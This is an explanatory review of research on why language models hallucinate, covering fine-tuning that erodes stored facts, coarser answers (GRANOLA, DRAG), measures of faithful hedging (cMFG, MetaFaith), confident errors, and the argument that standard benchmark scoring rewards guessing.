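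In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found stable attention patterns in a small model trained on invented biographies. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. A toy network with no attention layers behaved similarly, which suggests that the new facts corrupted the feed-forward memories. Consistent with this, Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward layers left accuracy on old facts at 78.2%, almost the same as training the whole network (78.0%).

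Even so, some of the old facts seem to survive. Dang and colleagues trained a model on facts about unknown people first and added facts about known people only at the end, a method they call KnownPatch. When the facts about known people made up 20% of the training data, the model was almost as accurate on old facts as one trained only on known people. Mixing the same examples throughout training worked less well. The test covered people who did not appear in fine-tuning, so the final examples could not have retaught those facts. The model had probably kept many of the old facts but become worse at recalling them.

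### Newer remedies

Filtering and relabelling both give up on teaching the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried to teach them without the harm, using self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one epoch and save a copy. They then train it on known and new facts together, penalizing it when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. This reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights did not work nearly as well.

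Other methods discard or avoid some of the changes that training makes to the weights. Sun and colleagues removed the largest 8% of changes in PaLM 2, which cut leakage by a median of 96% while the model still remembered the new text. They also rewrote surprising text to introduce the surprising idea in smaller steps, which cut leakage by 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. Ye and colleagues found that they could undo up to 90% of the changes without lowering accuracy, and that this sometimes raised it by more than 10%.

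If a model does not need to learn the new facts, developers can train only its attention layers. In Kaplan and colleagues' smallest model, this kept accuracy on old facts at 93.1%, and the model learned only 1% of the new ones. In larger models, they had to restrict training further, to a single part of the attention layers.

They also tested both remedies on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and replies that is closer to ordinary fine-tuning data. Standard training on 15,000 of its examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy on old facts by 7.4 points from its peak. The loss was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Attention-only training produced somewhat worse replies. An automatic judge preferred them 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for standard training and 52.3% for self-distillation.

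## Matching the precision and wording of an answer to the model's confidence

Better recall and safer fine-tuning still leave many questions that a model can't answer reliably. For those, the remedies are coarser answers and hedging.

### Less precise answers

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its sampled answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. All three have the right year, but the correct date is December 1, 1958. The model seems to have stored the year but given a full date anyway, perhaps because birthdays in its training text usually take that form.

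A standard test would mark all three answers wrong, and might also reject "1958". The team's alternative, GRANOLA (short for "granularity of labels"), gives each question a list of correct answers, from most to least specific. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list. It also gets a score for informativeness:

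informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1))

Here i is the position of the most specific match, and λ controls how quickly the score falls. If λ is 0.5, the three birthplaces score 1, 0.61 and 0.37. Wrong answers and "I don't know" score 0. To build the lists, the team gave a language model short Wikidata descriptions and asked it for coarser versions of the answers to 12,452 questions from EntityQuestions.

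They also introduced DRAG (decoding with response aggregation), a way to produce coarser answers. It samples several answers, then asks a language model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common. For Bils, it should return "1958". If the samples for a birthplace are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, it should return "Germany", whereas taking the most common answer would give "Hamburg".

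Yona and colleagues tested two PaLM 2 models. Accepting coarser answers raised measured accuracy by only about 5 points with ordinary decoding, because the models rarely gave coarser answers, but by nearly 20 points with DRAG. As subjects became more obscure, accuracy fell steeply when only exact answers counted, but leveled off when correct answers at any level of detail counted. They conclude that standard tests understate what models know, especially about rare subjects.

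The 20 points are the difference between two ways of scoring DRAG's answers, so they overstate its advantage over greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, the smaller model was wrong on 50% of questions and gave a correct but coarse answer to about 5%, which leaves about 45% exact. With DRAG, it was wrong on about 36%, declined to answer 7% and gave a correct but coarse answer to 20%, which leaves about 37% exact. DRAG reduced errors by more than a quarter, but it also lowered the share of exact answers by about 8 points. By these rounded figures, DRAG is more informative overall only if a coarse answer is worth more than about half as much as an exact one.

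### Whether a coarse answer shows knowledge

One question in GRANOLA is "Who is August von Hayek's child?" Both "Friedrich Hayek" and "an economist" count as correct. A model may answer "an economist" because it has some knowledge of the son, or only because it associates the surname with economics.

The team checked for trivial answers, which they define as answers someone could give from the question's template alone, with the name hidden. For example, "Earth" is a trivial answer to "Where was [X] born?" They told the model that wrote the lists to stop before it reached such answers, and deleted common ones such as "person" and "university". They then inspected 124 questions by hand and found trivial answers in 6% of cases, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer.

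"An economist" passes this check because nothing in "Who is [X]'s child?" suggests economics. But the check hides the name, and good guesses often depend on it. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that a model could guess "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name. DRAG would return "Russia" even if every sampled city were a guess, provided they were all Russian. Some of the apparent knowledge about obscure people may therefore be guesswork, and a baseline that guesses from the name alone would show how much. A birth year is much harder to guess from a name, so the Bils example is better evidence of partial knowledge.

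### Less decisive wording

A model can also keep its specific answer and hedge it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure whether its hedges match its confidence. For a response that makes n assertions:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to an assertion being true, judging only by its wording. Intrinsic confidence is 1 minus the share of resampled answers that contradict the assertion. The team resampled each answer 20 times and used a language model to judge both quantities.

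Suppose a model states without hedging that a bridge opened in 1931, and 8 of 20 resampled answers contradict the claim. The model's confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. An unhedged statement has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. A hedge that readers take to mean "60% likely" would raise faithfulness to 1, but one they take to mean "20% likely" would leave it at 0.6, because the measure penalizes too much hedging as well as too little.

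A plain average of these scores would favor models that are usually confident. For example, a model that never hedges and has an average confidence of 0.8 would score 0.8. The team therefore uses a measure called cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation), which sorts answers into ten bands of confidence and gives each band equal weight. A model that ignores its own confidence, for instance by never hedging, then scores about 0.5.

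In 2024, five Gemini and GPT models scored 0.52–0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because they never hedged. Asking them to hedge when unsure helped a little. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about mostly obscure subjects, but the same model scored only 0.59 on real search queries. Simply asking for less precise answers when unsure did not solve the problem either, with scores of 0.51–0.54.

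### Newer methods

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. (Aharoni was not a co-author.) Average scores were 0.36–0.54 without a request to hedge and 0.50–0.62 with the best of several simple requests for each dataset. Their own method adds an instruction, written by another language model, that describes the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. It requires no training. These are the scores on PopQA, the same set of obscure questions, with instructions written by GPT-4o:

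| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

For three of the four models, most of the gain came from the examples of hedging language, and the description of self-awareness added less. People preferred MetaFaith's responses to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

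Methods for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy can make its answers less faithful to that confidence. On PopQA, two such methods lowered the faithfulness scores of four models from 0.52–0.59 to 0.10–0.23, well below what a model would get if its answers did not depend on its confidence.

Liu and colleagues also tested the 2024 method of scoring decisiveness on 300 hedged answers. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for their own method. The 2024 team had reported good agreement, but they compared average scores for each hedging phrase, which can hide errors on individual answers. The low correlation casts some doubt on the 2024 scores for hedged answers, but it matters less for the finding that models didn't hedge unless asked, since a flat statement is easy to recognize.

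According to *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), the cMFG measure has a weakness too, because it penalizes models whose confidence stays within a narrow range, even if they hedge perfectly within it. A corrected version that covers only the range a model uses raised one of MetaFaith's scores from 0.51 to 0.63 and another from 0.64 to 0.67. The same paper describes a method for training models to hedge faithfully, with better results than MetaFaith. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead describes a method that rewrites answers after the model produces them, and also reports better results than prompting.

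*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that state-of-the-art models still typically score 0.5–0.7 on the original measure.

### Confident errors

The main objection to this approach is that a model can be consistent and wrong. If it repeats the same falsehood without hedging in all 20 samples, it gets the maximum faithfulness score of 1.

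In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for errors on questions that a model can answer. They took questions that three open models had answered correctly six times out of six, then repeated the questions after various introductions. Some introductions were designed to invite carelessness, but others asked for accurate answers. The models now got 3–14% of these questions wrong. For example, after a request to be truthful and accurate, Llama 3.1 changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

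Between 9% and 43% of these errors were high-certainty, meaning the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones. High-certainty errors therefore occurred on at most about 6% of the questions the models knew (0.14 × 0.43). Semantic entropy, one of the certainty measures, groups repeated answers by meaning, much as intrinsic confidence does. By that measure, 11% of Mistral's errors on one question set and 20% on the other were high-certainty. For the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, the figures were 23% and 31%.

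An earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), found a similar range of 10–40%. The same confident errors recurred under different introductions more often than expected by chance, and a larger model was no less confident in its errors. Methods that withhold an answer when the model's confidence is low missed many of these errors.

Neither study covers errors on questions that the model cannot answer, or on which it learned a falsehood, so neither shows how common confident errors are overall. The errors they do cover may be easier to detect than they seem, because the models were consistent when asked repeatedly in one way but gave the right answer when asked in another. Measuring confidence across several versions of a prompt should therefore expose some of these errors, but not a falsehood that the model repeats however it is asked.

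### Redefining hallucination

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* redefines hallucinations as confident errors, meaning false information that a model gives without appropriate qualification. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses a similar definition. Under this definition, a wrong answer with a suitable hedge is a hypothesis for the user to check. Errors a model makes when it is truly confident are "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

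The proposal would help with errors in answers the model is unsure about. A user who reads "probably 1931" has a reason to check the date, and Yona, Aharoni and Geva cite a user study suggesting that hedges reduce overreliance. The proposal also seems feasible, because a model needs to detect only its own confidence, which depends on its internal state and not on the outside world.

The proposal mostly just renames confident errors, though. An unhedged false statement misleads a user equally whether or not the model's confidence was genuine. The paper is also not entirely consistent, since it elsewhere says that a confident error remains a hallucination, "albeit a faithful one". And the errors in *HACK* don't fit the claim that only more knowledge can help, because Llama could already name the polar bear and needed more reliable recall.

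Training models to hedge faithfully is also difficult. A training example that hedges a fact becomes misleading if the model later learns that fact. A model could also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, instead of drawing on its own confidence.

### Calibration and discrimination

Yona and colleagues argue that hedging is necessary because models can't reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones. They distinguish two properties of a confidence score. A score is calibrated if answers with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, and likewise at every other level. It discriminates well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers are wrong.

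A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect discrimination gives an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. Published results for factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

The team simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, with nearly perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. The system could reduce errors only by withholding the answers with the lowest confidence. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% of all questions meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Out of 100 questions, the system would answer about 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and decline the other 59. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still discard about 28% of the correct answers. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

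These figures depend on the simulated distributions of confidence, but the general tradeoff is hard to avoid. Hedging lets the system give all 100 answers, but it doesn't improve the underlying confidence scores, so the scores of right and wrong answers still overlap. The user has to decide which hedged answers to rely on. This can be an improvement, because someone choosing a film can set a lower threshold than someone checking a drug dose.

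Poor discrimination is compatible with the finding that a classifier reading a model's internal states ranks right answers above wrong ones. The ranking compares answers to the same question, while withholding answers requires comparisons across questions. Suppose the right answer to one question scores 0.3 and a wrong one 0.1, while the right answer to another question scores 0.9 and a wrong one 0.6. The ranking is perfect for both questions. But if the model gives the right answer to the first and the wrong answer to the second, any threshold low enough to keep the right answer (0.3) also keeps the wrong one (0.6).

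Better classifiers might narrow the gap, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* says they are worth looking for. But it also says there is probably no single signal of truth for the whole range of obscure facts.

### Training statistics and tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a different account, which begins with the statistics of pre-training. They compare generating true statements with the task of classifying statements as valid or invalid, and prove that

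error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pre-training. The classifier is the language model, and it counts a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each correct birthday has 364 incorrect alternatives, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a birthday never appeared in training, there is no pattern in the data to infer it from, and the classifier does little better than chance. With a misclassification rate near one half, the lower bound on the error rate approaches 100%. A related result implies that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

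The second part of the account explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores higher on average than abstaining. If tests instead deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalizing expressions of uncertainty, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others.

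In both accounts, models give specific answers when they should express doubt, partly because of standard scoring. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", the kind of difference GRANOLA measures. But GRANOLA's informativeness score is 0 for both wrong answers and "I don't know", so on its own it would still reward guessing.

They differ most on what the model knows. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1 in three attempts. The real date is in autumn. Unlike the answers about Bils, these share nothing useful, so the model most likely never learned the date. The statistical account explains such cases well, but it explains less about why a model that has stored the answer "polar bear" would say "Arctic fox".

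The accounts may mostly describe different facts. The bound is strongest for facts that appear once or never in training. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly all the facts they studied were encoded, but those facts came from Wikipedia and probably appear in training many times.

Kalai and colleagues would change what tests reward, while *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* proposes training models to report their confidence. It also doubts that models can reliably detect their own errors. If they can't, better scoring would discourage bluffing, but models would still have to withhold or hedge many correct answers.
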